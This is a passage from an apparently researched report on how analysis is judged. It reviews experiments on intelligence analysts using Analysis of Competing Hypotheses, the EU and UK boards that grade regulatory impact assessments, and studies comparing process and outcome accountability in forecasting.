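*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most detailed test on working analysts, conducted at a British intelligence organization. Fifty analysts with an average of 14 months' experience took part during a training course. A randomly chosen half took a half-day class in ACH and then used it on a problem. The other half solved the same problem before taking the class.

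The problem concerned a man captured in an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned 12 facts about him, such as his age group and languages, and what percentage of each tribe shared each characteristic. They could assume that all the information was true. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the third tribe, the Conda, and chances of 31%, 15% and 8% for the other tribes.

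| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether changed assumptions would alter the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

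Totals below 25 exclude analysts whose answers the researchers could not assess. Someone guessing at random would pick the right tribe one time in four, so neither group did well.

ACH did make the analysts more thorough in some ways. A grader comparing the two sets of papers would probably have preferred those with a sensitivity check and a discussion of which evidence mattered. But these papers were no more likely to name the right tribe, which is a reason to doubt that such features indicate an accurate judgment.

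Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the method's central rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Nineteen combined the evidence for and against each tribe, as most of the control group did. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts apply it after a short course, which may differ from ACH as Heuer intended. But the analysts had good reason to break the rule, because following it discards information. Britain's Defence Intelligence also departs from the rule, instructing analysts in its manual to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

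Analysts in the control group were instructed to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Sixteen of the 25 drew a matrix without being asked. So the experiment compared ACH with a few sentences of good advice. An agency could reasonably conclude that the advice works as well as half a day of training, but not that analysts need no guidance.

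After solving the problem, the same 50 analysts gave a probability for each tribe. Their probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it, compared with 0.33 for random numbers. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from ACH reducing the error by 0.02 to ACH increasing it by 0.11, so any benefit on this problem was probably small. The researchers had already published these results in 2018, and people sometimes cite the two articles as if they were separate experiments.

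The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, because the man belonged to exactly one tribe. On average they added up to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group, though this difference could also be due to chance.

ACH clearly improved analysts' ratings of how useful each of the 12 facts was. The ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the control group. But within the ACH group, those who rated the facts better were hardly any more accurate. This may be because ACH makes analysts look closely at each fact but then combine the facts with a crude rule.

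### Messier evidence

Because real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented cases and asked them to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with official reliability ratings. Three of the cases mirrored the other three, so the researchers could check whether people treated equivalent evidence the same way.

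The cases had no objectively correct answers, so the researchers tested whether each participant's judgments were consistent. Participants first said what probability each phrase or rating implied. One participant might read "likely" as 75%, the best informant as 95% accurate and the worst as 55% accurate. If the background check and the worst informant pointed to a street artist and the best informant to a gang member, Bayes' rule would then give an 84% chance of a gang member.

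The ACH group was no more consistent than the control group on any measure compared. Both groups gave answers less extreme than their own readings of the evidence implied. ACH users also gave weight to evidence that should have favoured neither hypothesis. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, their claim supports neither hypothesis, but an analyst may be tempted to mark it as "consistent" with the one the informant named. The participants were members of the public with only a brief introduction to ACH, so trained analysts might have avoided this mistake.

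Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' rule down into smaller judgments. Neither method made people more accurate. The result of Bayes' rule is only as accurate as the numbers people put into it, so simply replacing ACH with the formula, as the worked matrix might suggest, may not improve agencies' judgments.

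ACH users in that experiment also tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. The tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. This is a serious weakness for intelligence work, because ten reports that repeat a single source can fill ten rows of an ACH matrix.

### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

ACH might still be worth using if it reduced confirmation bias, as it was designed to do. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced this bias in people without analytic experience but not in experienced analysts, partly because the analysts were less biased to begin with. The study had only 24 participants divided among four conditions, too few for firm conclusions. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received evidence.

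Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case in which a suspect appeared guilty and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both chose more questions that could clear the suspect than ones that could incriminate him. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

The standard ACH matrix may not have the best layout. An experiment published in 2024 gave 161 people, mostly students, the same information as text, as a standard matrix, or as a matrix with the hypotheses in rows. Those who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence. The standard layout had no such advantage over plain text. Reading along a row lets people consider all the evidence on one hypothesis before the next, which may be easier than switching between hypotheses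 with each new item.

The same researchers also tested 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets at the start of their training. Twelve relied only on supporting evidence, nine only on contradicting evidence, as ACH prescribes, and 41 weighed both. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of those who weighed both changed their answer accordingly, but only a third of those who relied on contradicting evidence did. Nine people are too few to prove much, but if this sample is typical, only about one analyst in five relies solely on supporting evidence, which is the fault ACH is meant to correct, and the rule ACH teaches is no better.

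### What reviews of the evidence conclude

Some research supports structured techniques. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Robert Folker of the US Air Force concluded from tests in 2000 that analysts would benefit from more structured methods. Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 techniques concluded that ACH was effective and that the evidence for it was highly credible. But that review predates the experiments with 50 British analysts, 227 Canadians and 191 law students, and most earlier ACH experiments were very small. Another systematic review reported support for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, but also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for disconfirming evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth step of ACH.

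A more recent review covered seven articles on six ACH experiments. The two reviewers found that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit for judgment and may harm it, though parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to make it compulsory. One of the reviewers had worked on several of the experiments. Mandel was also an author of three of the experiments described above, so more tests by other teams would be valuable. The results from Whitesmith and from Maegherman and colleagues, who worked separately, are consistent with his.

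Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) object to structured techniques more generally. They argue that a technique designed to correct a bias in one direction can push analysts too far in the other. A procedure that makes analysts doubt their conclusions might help overconfident officials like those Friedman studied, but it would make the underconfident Canadian analysts even less confident. Chang and colleagues also warn that each extra step requires another subjective judgment, so the final answer may vary more from one analyst to the next.

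In 2016, RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that agencies were strongly promoting the techniques but had made little effort to learn whether they worked. RAND interviewed analysts and examined a set of real reports to show how agencies could evaluate the techniques, but reached no firm conclusion about their value.

### Looser structure and online groups

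ACH's problem may be its rigid sequence of steps. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded work on alternatives through its CREATE programme, which combined structured reasoning with crowdsourcing. One CREATE project, TRACE, is an online tool that supports analysts without making them follow a fixed order. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) report early results suggesting that a light structure works better than a rigid one.

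The TRACE team later compared three groups of American graduates recruited online. One group worked without help, one followed a technique with fixed steps, and one used TRACE. The TRACE group produced the best reasoning. The fixed-step technique resembled ACH but had no matrix and let people count supporting evidence, so the result is weak evidence about ACH.

The outcome was also the quality of the written reasoning, and nobody has shown that this correlates with accuracy. A tool that prompts people to write about alternatives will raise their scores on a rubric that rewards writing about alternatives. To show that the tool improves judgment, researchers need problems with known answers or forecasts they can check later.

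The same caution applies to SWARM, the University of Melbourne's platform in the CREATE programme, where groups discuss a problem and draft a report together. The 64 reports in the grading experiment by Marcoci and colleagues came from trials of SWARM. The experiment did not compare them with ordinary reports, so it can't show that SWARM improves reasoning or accuracy.

Diagramming an argument is another way to add structure. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* tests Toulmin's scheme, which separates a claim from its evidence and from the principle that connects them. Participants used the scheme to evaluate two articles of about 2,000 words each, and it helped with only one. They found the diagrams difficult to make, and people who had read the same article drew very different ones.

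### Correcting and combining judgments

An agency can also improve probabilities after analysts have given them. The simplest method, which researchers call coherentization, is to adjust the probabilities so that they add up correctly. Suppose an analyst gives four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the closest set that adds up to 100%.

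In the British experiment, this correction reduced the average error across both groups from 0.23 to 0.15, and the difference between the ACH and control groups almost disappeared. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% less than the original figure. Averaging the probabilities of just three analysts provided most of that benefit. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more coherent did not reduce the error further.

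These gains are less impressive than they look. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe a 25% chance would have had an error of about 0.135, lower than the typical analyst's even after the correction. Someone who repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of 0.095, almost as low as that of all 50 analysts' averaged estimates. Much of the improvement came from removing extreme or impossible answers. But averaging the analysts' estimates also improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not.

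The results come from one problem with one set of correct answers, so an agency should test these methods on its own forecasts. They take little effort to try. Three analysts could each write down a probability before discussing the draft, and the agency could later compare their average with the figure in the report. It could also move cautious forecasts away from 50%, the correction that worked on the Canadian record. Mandel (2019) recommends that agencies examine such methods closely.

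Averaging analysts' estimates creates a problem for the tradecraft standards, which require a report to explain its judgments. Three analysts' estimates may average 60% when each analyst has different reasons. The author would have to describe those differences, or the report might give a tidy argument that none of the analysts fully believes.

Brief training in probability is another option. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested 43 analysts before and just after a short lesson on organizing the information in a problem by drawing trees that divide an imagined group of cases into smaller groups. The share of analysts who always chose the hypothesis they had rated as more probable rose from 53% to 83%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, and the experiment did not test whether it lasted.

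### What defenders of the techniques say

Defenders object that laboratory problems are too short and neat. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help when the evidence is clear and complete, it is unlikely to help when the evidence is vague or deceptive. This is plausible, but ACH is also meant to help analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which may be its most useful contribution to the standard on alternatives. The British problem couldn't test this because it named all four hypotheses, and 48 of the 50 analysts listed them. A better test would leave the true explanation out of the instructions and count how many analysts come up with it.

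Poor training could also explain the results. *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (2025), which Gustafson co-wrote, argues that countries and agencies teach the techniques differently, and that research often overlooks this and so gives a distorted picture of how well the techniques work. A longer course might produce better results, but the British analysts took their own organization's course, so the experiment is good evidence about the training they would have received anyway. An agency that thinks it has a better course can test it by randomly assigning analysts to it.

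Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that researchers should assess the quality of analysis rather than its accuracy, because even good judgments are uncertain and circumstances change. This objection to measuring accuracy has some merit for single forecasts, but less for the British problem, where the correct probabilities followed from the information given. It also fits poorly with his claim that ACH is proven to help analysts avoid common errors, since avoiding errors should make them more accurate on average.

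His case is stronger on record-keeping. A matrix shows which hypotheses and evidence the analyst considered, and colleagues can use it to find where they disagree. But the record is useful only if it reflects how the analyst reached the conclusion, and in the British experiment nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. An attentive reviewer could catch such a mismatch. To test whether reviewers do, an agency could plant errors in a set of reports, attach the matrices to half of them, and count how many errors the reviewers find in each half.

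## How is government policy analysis graded?

Officials who draft new laws have to analyse them before anyone knows how well they will work. In an impact assessment, they describe the problem, compare ways of dealing with it and estimate the effects of each. The EU and Britain both have independent bodies that grade these documents, often while the policy is still a draft, so a poor grade can delay the policy or lead to changes. ODNI's graders, by contrast, score intelligence reports after readers have received them.

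### The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up its Regulatory Scrutiny Board in 2015. According to the Commission's *What it does*, the Board has nine full-time members: a director-general as chair, four other senior Commission officials and four outside experts. They normally serve a single three-year term and have no other policy duties. The Board therefore works independently of the departments it grades, although most of its members come from the Commission.

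Board members check whether a department has defined the problem clearly, compared the options, measured the effects and used solid evidence. They then give an opinion that is positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, the department must revise the assessment and submit it again. If the second opinion is also negative, only a designated vice-president can ask the commissioners to decide whether to go ahead anyway. The Board also grades some evaluations of existing laws, but the Commission can publish those whatever the grade.

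The opinions can be detailed. In the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act*, the Board told the department to remove repetition and analyse all four problems in the same way throughout. The Board first gave a negative opinion on the Industrial Accelerator Act, then let a new version proceed on condition that the department made further changes (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, *Impact assessment accompanying the proposal for an Industrial Decarbonisation Accelerator Act*).

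About 40% of impact assessments get a negative opinion, according to *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, which takes the figure from a 2023 report. The main weaknesses are in defining the problem and comparing options. On average, only 40% of assessments fully estimate the costs, and even fewer fully estimate the benefits. The number of assessments varies a lot with the political calendar. The Board examined 50 in 2023 but only three in 2024, an election year, and declined to draw any conclusions from those three.

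Many proposals never reach the Board because they have no impact assessment. The Council of the EU's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) reports that only 23 of the 48 legislative proposals in 2025 that came from the Commission's published work programmes had an impact assessment. For another 23, the Commission instead issued a staff document within three months to justify the proposal. RegWatchEurope's *RWE omnibus project results and recommendations* reports that the first six of the Commission's 2025 packages to simplify EU law, which covered more than 50 existing laws, had no impact assessments.

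In April 2026 the Commission announced that the Board would examine more proposals but rate only the major ones. Narrower or urgent proposals will get recommendations without a rating (European Commission, *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, 2026). This should expose more analysis to outside criticism, but it will make future pass rates hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee

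The government appoints the British committee's members through open competition. They are economists and generalists from business and universities, and they grade impact assessments of new regulations and the options assessments that departments write at an earlier stage. The overall rating is green ("fit for purpose") or red ("not fit for purpose"). If a first draft has serious weaknesses, the committee usually sends the department a private warning, called an initial review notice, and the department can revise the draft before the final rating.

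The latest figures are in the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026), which covers 122 assessments since a new framework began in 2023:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First submission | 70% green |
| First submission | 28% received an initial review notice |
| First submission | 2% red without a notice, because the department had already published the assessment |
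| After scrutiny | 95% green, with 6 of the 122 red |

The housing ministry did worst, with 60% of its first submissions not fit for purpose, followed by the Home Office with 50%. Transport did best, but one in seven of its first submissions still failed. These comparisons need some care because some departments had as few as five submissions, so a single assessment changes their result by 20 percentage points.

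Committee members also rate each assessment's summary of the proposal's expected effects and its plan for checking later whether the policy worked. The possible ratings are good, satisfactory, weak or very weak. About 80% of the summaries and 84% of the plans were good or satisfactory. But neither rating affects the overall grade, so a department can get a green rating for a policy that it has no adequate plan to evaluate.

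The committee gives a red rating to warn ministers and Parliament that the evidence is weak, but ministers can still go ahead with the policy. In February 2026 it gave red ratings to the housing ministry's assessments for two major policies, one on the energy efficiency of new buildings and the other on the quality of rented homes.

### American scorecards

American agencies write similar documents, called regulatory impact analyses. A White House office reviews them and can return a draft rule to the agency, but it does not publish scores. Outside researchers have therefore made their own scorecards, though a low score cannot block a rule.

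In *Assessing Regulatory Impact Analyses* (2000), one of the best-known studies grading government policy analysis, Robert Hahn and colleagues used a checklist to review analyses of major health, safety and environmental rules. The checklist included whether the agency had estimated net benefits and discussed alternatives. Most of the analyses did not quantify net benefits. Graders should find it fairly easy to agree on whether an analysis contains an estimate, but this kind of checklist gives a careless estimate the same credit as a careful one.

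The market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University also tried to measure quality, through its Regulatory Report Card. Its evaluators scored major rules proposed between 2008 and 2013 on twelve criteria, each from 0 to 5. Four criteria covered openness, such as whether readers could trace the data, four covered the analysis itself, and four covered whether the agency appeared to have used it. In *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* (2012), Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin concluded that quality was generally low but varied widely.

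Neither scorecard shows how good American analysis is today. The criteria on use are still interesting because none of the nine intelligence standards covers whether an assessment influenced a decision. But agencies can easily satisfy these criteria after the fact, since the evidence is mostly what the agency wrote when it announced the rule. An agency could choose a policy first and then cite the parts of the analysis that support it.

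### Do the graders agree, and do drafts improve?

Neither the Board nor the British committee appears to have published figures on how well its graders agree. Each issues a single group opinion, so outsiders can't see whether the members would have given the same rating on their own. Agreement matters more when grades are pass-or-fail, because a small disagreement about a borderline draft can decide whether it is sent back.

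Pass rates also depend on how strict the graders are. Sweden's equivalent body, the Swedish Better Regulation Council, found 41% of impact assessments acceptable in 2025 (*Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise*, 2026). Britain's rate for first submissions was 70%. The gap may mean that Swedish officials write worse assessments or that their graders expect more.

There is better evidence that drafts improve after a poor review. Judging by the British figures, about nine in ten drafts that received a notice later got a green rating. Some of these higher ratings probably reflect real improvement, since the committee tells departments what is missing and they have time to add it. For instance, the Treasury's assessment of a financial services bill got a green rating in May 2026 partly because it "now identifies a range of longlisted and shortlisted options", according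 to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* (2026).

The rise from 70% to 95% probably overstates the improvement, though. The committee that asked for the changes also decides whether they are good enough. And if its ratings contain random error, a few drafts that failed by bad luck would pass the second time even without changes. A separate panel could measure the improvement better by grading both versions of each assessment without knowing which came first.

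### Do the grades change decisions?

Poor grades delay some proposals. On 9 November 2026 the Board gave a negative opinion on the impact assessment for new EU tobacco rules. The Commission had planned to propose the rules in December, but the date is now uncertain, according to *Megtorpant a dohánytermékekre vonatkozó szigorítás Brüsszelben* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság.

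The Board's negative opinions don't always stop a proposal. In May and November 2021, it gave negative opinions on a law that would require large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. The Commission proposed the law anyway in February 2022. Vaping Post's *أوروبا* (2026) puts the delay at about a year, though Vaping Post is a trade publication with an obvious interest in the tobacco rules.

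Later events suggest that the Board had noticed real problems with this law when it criticized the weak case for legislation and the lack of analysis of the effects on small firms. In 2025, soon after the law was adopted, the Commission moved to postpone parts of it. The Commission also proposed changes to a related law on company reporting, to exempt smaller firms, simplify the reporting standard and bring the size threshold into line with the supply-chain law. Bruegel points out that the Board had raised all three issues in its original opinion.

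This is weak evidence that the grades predict how well laws will work. The reporting law had received a passing grade, with reservations, and people pay attention to these opinions now because the laws ran into trouble. Laws with equally critical opinions may have worked well without anyone going back to check. Researchers could take all the proposals the Board graded in a given period and check whether lawmakers later had to postpone or rewrite those with poor first grades more often than the rest. Even this would be hard to interpret, because a department may have fixed the problems before lawmakers adopted the law.

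Delay also hurts the graders politically. In March 2026 the British government was considering abolishing the Regulatory Policy Committee, and a finance ministry official told lawmakers that it was reviewing whether the committee had slowed reforms (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision*). The committee was still publishing at the end of October.

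### How the criteria compare with ICD 203

Most of the nine intelligence standards have a rough counterpart in policy analysis:

| ICD 203 standard | Nearest criterion for policy analysis |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Quality of the evidence and data |
| 2. Uncertainty | Treatment of uncertainty in the estimated costs and benefits |
| 3. Information, assumptions and judgments | Clear explanation of methods and models |
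| 4. Alternatives | Range of options |
| 5. Relevance and implications | Definition of the problem and analysis of its effects |
| 6. Logic | Reasons for preferring one option |
| 7. Change from earlier judgments | Use of evaluations of the existing law |
| 8. Accurate judgments | Plan for checking whether the policy worked |
| 9. Visual information | None |

In the fourth row, an alternative under ICD 203 is usually another explanation or possible future, while in policy analysis it is another action the government could take. An intelligence analyst might ask whether Marovia is only bluffing about the port of Kessa. An official in neighbouring Tovia, which imports fuel through the port, would also have to decide whether to buy fuel elsewhere, ration it or do nothing.

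Policy analysis has an advantage in the eighth row, at least in Britain. Departments there have to say how they will find out whether a regulation worked, while ICD 203 requires no such plan.

The largest difference is that an impact assessment compares the costs and benefits of options and usually recommends one. American intelligence analysts are not supposed to recommend policy. One reason is that an analyst who has argued for a policy may find it harder to report evidence that it is failing. Another is that the choice depends on the government's goals, which elected leaders should set. An analyst can tell Tovia's government that the port is likely to close, but that forecast alone doesn't determine what the government should do.

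### What a rubric for advice needs to add

An extension of the port example shows what ICD 203 would miss. Suppose Tovia could sign a $10 million contract for rail deliveries now. If the port closes and there is no contract, businesses will lose $12 million and two people will die because hospitals run short of fuel. The contract would prevent all of this. Let $p$ be the probability of a closure and $v$ the amount, in millions of dollars, that the government is willing to spend to prevent one death. On average, the contract is worth its price if:

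$$p(12 + 2v) > 10 \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad v > \frac{10/p - 12}{2}$$

With a 65% chance of a closure, the contract is worthwhile if the government would spend more than about $1.7 million to prevent a death. Two advisers could agree on every fact and still make opposite recommendations because one would spend $1 million and the other $3 million. A report could meet all nine standards without mentioning that its recommendation depends on the amount chosen.

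The break-even value also depends on the probability of a closure. ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, and over that range the break-even value falls from about $3.1 million to $0.25 million. If an adviser writes only that a closure is likely and recommends the contract, the minister can't tell how much the advice depends on the forecast and how much on the value of preventing a death.

Now suppose the adviser left out a third option, a rationing plan that would cost Tovia $1 million to prepare and would send fuel to hospitals first. The plan would prevent both deaths but none of the business losses. At a 65% chance of closure, its average cost would be $1 million plus 65% of $12 million, or $8.8 million. Rationing would save the same lives as the contract for less money, whatever value the government put on preventing a death. It would be cheaper at any chance of closure below 75%. An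 adviser who compared only the contract with doing nothing could have done every calculation correctly and still recommended the wrong option.

These calculations assume that Tovia wants the lowest average cost, including the value of the lives. If the government's main aim is to keep every factory supplied, rationing fails and the contract is the better choice. Analysts should therefore state the objective their advice is based on, so that a minister with a different one knows not to follow it.

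A rubric for advice needs at least three criteria that ICD 203 lacks:

- **Objectives.** The adviser should say what the recommendation is meant to achieve, who chose that aim, and whether another reasonable aim would change the answer.
- **Omitted options.** The grader should look for plausible actions that the adviser did not consider, including doing nothing. Counting the options isn't enough, because an adviser can add several bad ones to make the favourite look better.
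- **Contested values.** The adviser should identify the value judgments that could reverse the recommendation and, where possible, give the point at which it changes. These may include how to weigh lives against money, the future against the present, or one group's losses against another's gains.

The existing systems cover the analysis of options best, but the analyst may have little freedom in it because EU governments or the European Parliament have often specified the preferred option beforehand. In that case, a grader should judge whether the analyst discloses this and still shows what the other options would have cost.

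Objectives and values are harder to grade because graders try to stay out of politics. The Board leaves policy objectives to the commissioners, and the British Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion covers "the evidence and analysis presented in the impact assessment, not the policy itself" (*RPC opinion*, 2026). But a grader can check whether an adviser has disclosed a value judgment without saying whether it is right. In the port example, the grader would ask for the $1.7 million figure and leave the minister to decide whether preventing a death is worth more than that.

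The tobacco opinion shows why graders should score these questions separately. According to press accounts cited by Vaping Post, the Board questioned the evidence that vaping leads people to smoke and whether the proposed measures were proportionate. Better data could settle whether vaping leads to smoking, but proportionality depends partly on how much governments should restrict adults' choices to protect their health, which people can disagree about even when they agree on all the data. The commissioners can't tell from a single negative rating which of these problems they have.

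## How do people behave when they are judged on process?

People who know how they will be graded adapt their work to the grading. If the standards describe good analysis and graders apply them well, reports get better. But analysts can also learn to please the grader without thinking harder about the question. Psychologists have studied both reactions by making some people answer for their process (*process accountability*) and others for their outcomes (*outcome accountability*).

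### Blame for missed threats and for false alarms

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that American agencies are stuck in "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed the agencies for failing to connect pieces of evidence after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for drawing too many connections after the invasion of Iraq. An agency that has just missed a threat issues more warnings, which produces more false alarms. When critics complain about the false alarms, the agency issues fewer warnings.

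Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study such choices, shows why neither swing makes the analysis better. Suppose that evidence of trouble varies in strength, is usually stronger before a crisis than in quiet times, and follows a normal distribution in both cases. The agency issues a warning when the evidence is stronger than some threshold $c$:

$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi(d' - c) \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \Phi(-c)$$

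Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The gap between the average strength of evidence before crises and in quiet times is $d'$, in standard deviations, and the threshold is measured from the quiet-time average. These are the results for an invented agency that faces 100 crises and 100 quiet periods:

| Agency | Crises it warns of | Crises it misses | False alarms |
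|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid of false alarms ($d'=1$, $c=1$) | 50 | 50 | 16 |
| In between ($d'=1$, $c=0.5$) | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| Afraid of missing a crisis ($d'=1$, $c=0$) | 84 | 16 | 50 |
| Better analysis ($d'=1.5$, $c=0.75$) | 77 | 23 | 23 |

The agency makes 66 mistakes after either swing. Only better analysis or better information substantially reduces the total. A government that fears a missed attack far more than a false alarm may reasonably prefer the results in the third row, but that preference depends on its values and doesn't measure the analysts' skill.

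An organization that expects blame whatever it does has good reason to protect itself. In a companion chapter, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe the first version of ICD 203 as mainly process accountability and set out the worry that such systems decay into "Potemkin-village facades" meant to deflect outsiders' questions. When a forecast fails, the agency can reply that its analysts followed the standards. This defence is sometimes fair, because good analysis can fail, but it works just as well for an analyst who filled in the right sections without much thought. The argument comes from research on other organizations, and the chapter does not measure how often this happens in intelligence.

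Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to score accuracy as well as process, using numerical probabilities. They also want agencies to test whether analysts with good process ratings make more accurate forecasts, and point out that agencies already have the ratings. They admit that nobody knows how much accuracy could improve. They understand why no agency wants to go first, since it would expose its mistakes and might prove less accurate than a prediction market.

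### The case against scoring accuracy

The main objection to outcome accountability is that it punishes bad luck. Tetlock and Mellers express the problem with a simple model of pay:

$$w = s + b(a + e)$$

Analysts can be paid a fixed salary plus a bonus for results, which depend on both effort and luck. The more results depend on luck, the more analysts will prefer a fixed salary with no bonus and a set of rules they can be sure of following.

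People also manipulate outcome measures. The food company Heinz once paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services. This produced steady growth on paper but cost the company money. Intelligence managers could do something similar by adding easy questions. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a probability $p$ can expect a score of $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance and 0.24 for one with a 60% chance. An analyst who sticks to safe predictions will therefore look about five times better than an equally skilled colleague with a hard subject.

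Other objections are about what counts as right. An expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years, but not within five, was wrong about the timing but closer than most other experts. Analysts may also defend an exaggerated warning as the right mistake, because missing a real attack would have been worse.

Most of these problems have partial remedies, such as giving analysts the same questions. Analysts who exaggerate a threat are deciding which mistakes to risk, which is the minister's choice, and a numerical record would expose this. Luck is harder to deal with, because averaging it out takes more judgments than many analysts make. Analysts may also take a proposal to score their accuracy as an accusation. Tetlock and Mellers note that people tend to demand outcome measures for institutions they distrust, such as test results for public schools or hiring figures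 for large companies.

### Laboratory experiments

Early experiments, reviewed in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), mostly favoured process accountability. In one of the best-known studies, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge others' attitudes. Those who expected to explain their methods in an interview gave better-calibrated probabilities than those whose reward depended on accuracy. One explanation is that pressure for results causes stress but gives no guidance on how to improve. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared such pressure to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

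The type of task matters too. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found, according to Patil and colleagues, that outcome accountability made people worse at simple tasks that called for step-by-step analysis, but better at "configural" tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Much intelligence work is configural. For example, the meaning of patrol boats at Kessa depends on whether Marovia has announced a naval exercise.

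These experiments are a poor guide to ICD 203 because, as Patil and colleagues explain, most of them did not tell participants what the interviewer would consider a good method. People who don't know what their audience wants tend to consider several sides of a question, because they may have to defend their answer against any of them. Intelligence analysts know what graders want because ODNI publishes the standards, so they can aim for that instead. The interviews may also have made participants feel that the researchers valued their views, whereas many of those judged on outcomes simply received a bonus or didn't.

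Later results are less favourable. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* states its finding in its title. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve judgments on tasks that were politically charged or involved a lot of randomness, and sometimes made them worse. Strategic forecasting tasks often have both features.

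### A ten-month test with forecasters

The experiment closest to intelligence work ran from August 2014 to June 2015, in the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA. It had 1,850 participants, mostly highly educated Americans, and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone except a comparison group took a 90-minute forecasting course, which covered checking how often similar events had happened, looking for evidence, updating forecasts and reviewing mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both equally.

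The process score had two halves. The first counted four kinds of activity, such as updating forecasts and linking to sources, that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years. For the second, trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated participants' written explanations for usefulness and for insightful use of the course's guidelines. They did not see the probability that went with each explanation. About 11 people rated each explanation, far more than grade an intelligence report.

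The table shows how accurate each group's averaged forecasts were, with the published Brier scores halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale. It also shows how often readers who viewed an explanation changed their own forecasts because of it.

| Judged on | Brier score | Views that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.140 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.150 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The process group was significantly less accurate than the accuracy group or the mixed group. Individual members of the accuracy and process groups did about equally well on early questions, but those judged on accuracy did better on later ones. Individuals in the mixed group did about as well as those judged on accuracy.

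Process accountability did help people share what they knew, which is useful to an agency whose job is to inform others. Readers found explanations from the process and mixed groups more useful and changed their forecasts more often after reading them. When readers changed a forecast, it improved 85% of the time, whichever group the explanation came from.

A comparison group that nobody held accountable scored 0.205, worse than all three. The researchers recruited this group separately and gave it no training, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the effects of accountability. Against that baseline, judging people on process appears to achieve about three-fifths of the improvement that judging them on accuracy does.

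The gap between the process and accuracy groups was much smaller for individuals, at about 0.009, than for the groups' averaged forecasts, at 0.025. A mathematical identity suggests why. For any question:

$$\text{average individual score} = \text{score of the averaged forecast} + \text{variance of the forecasts}$$

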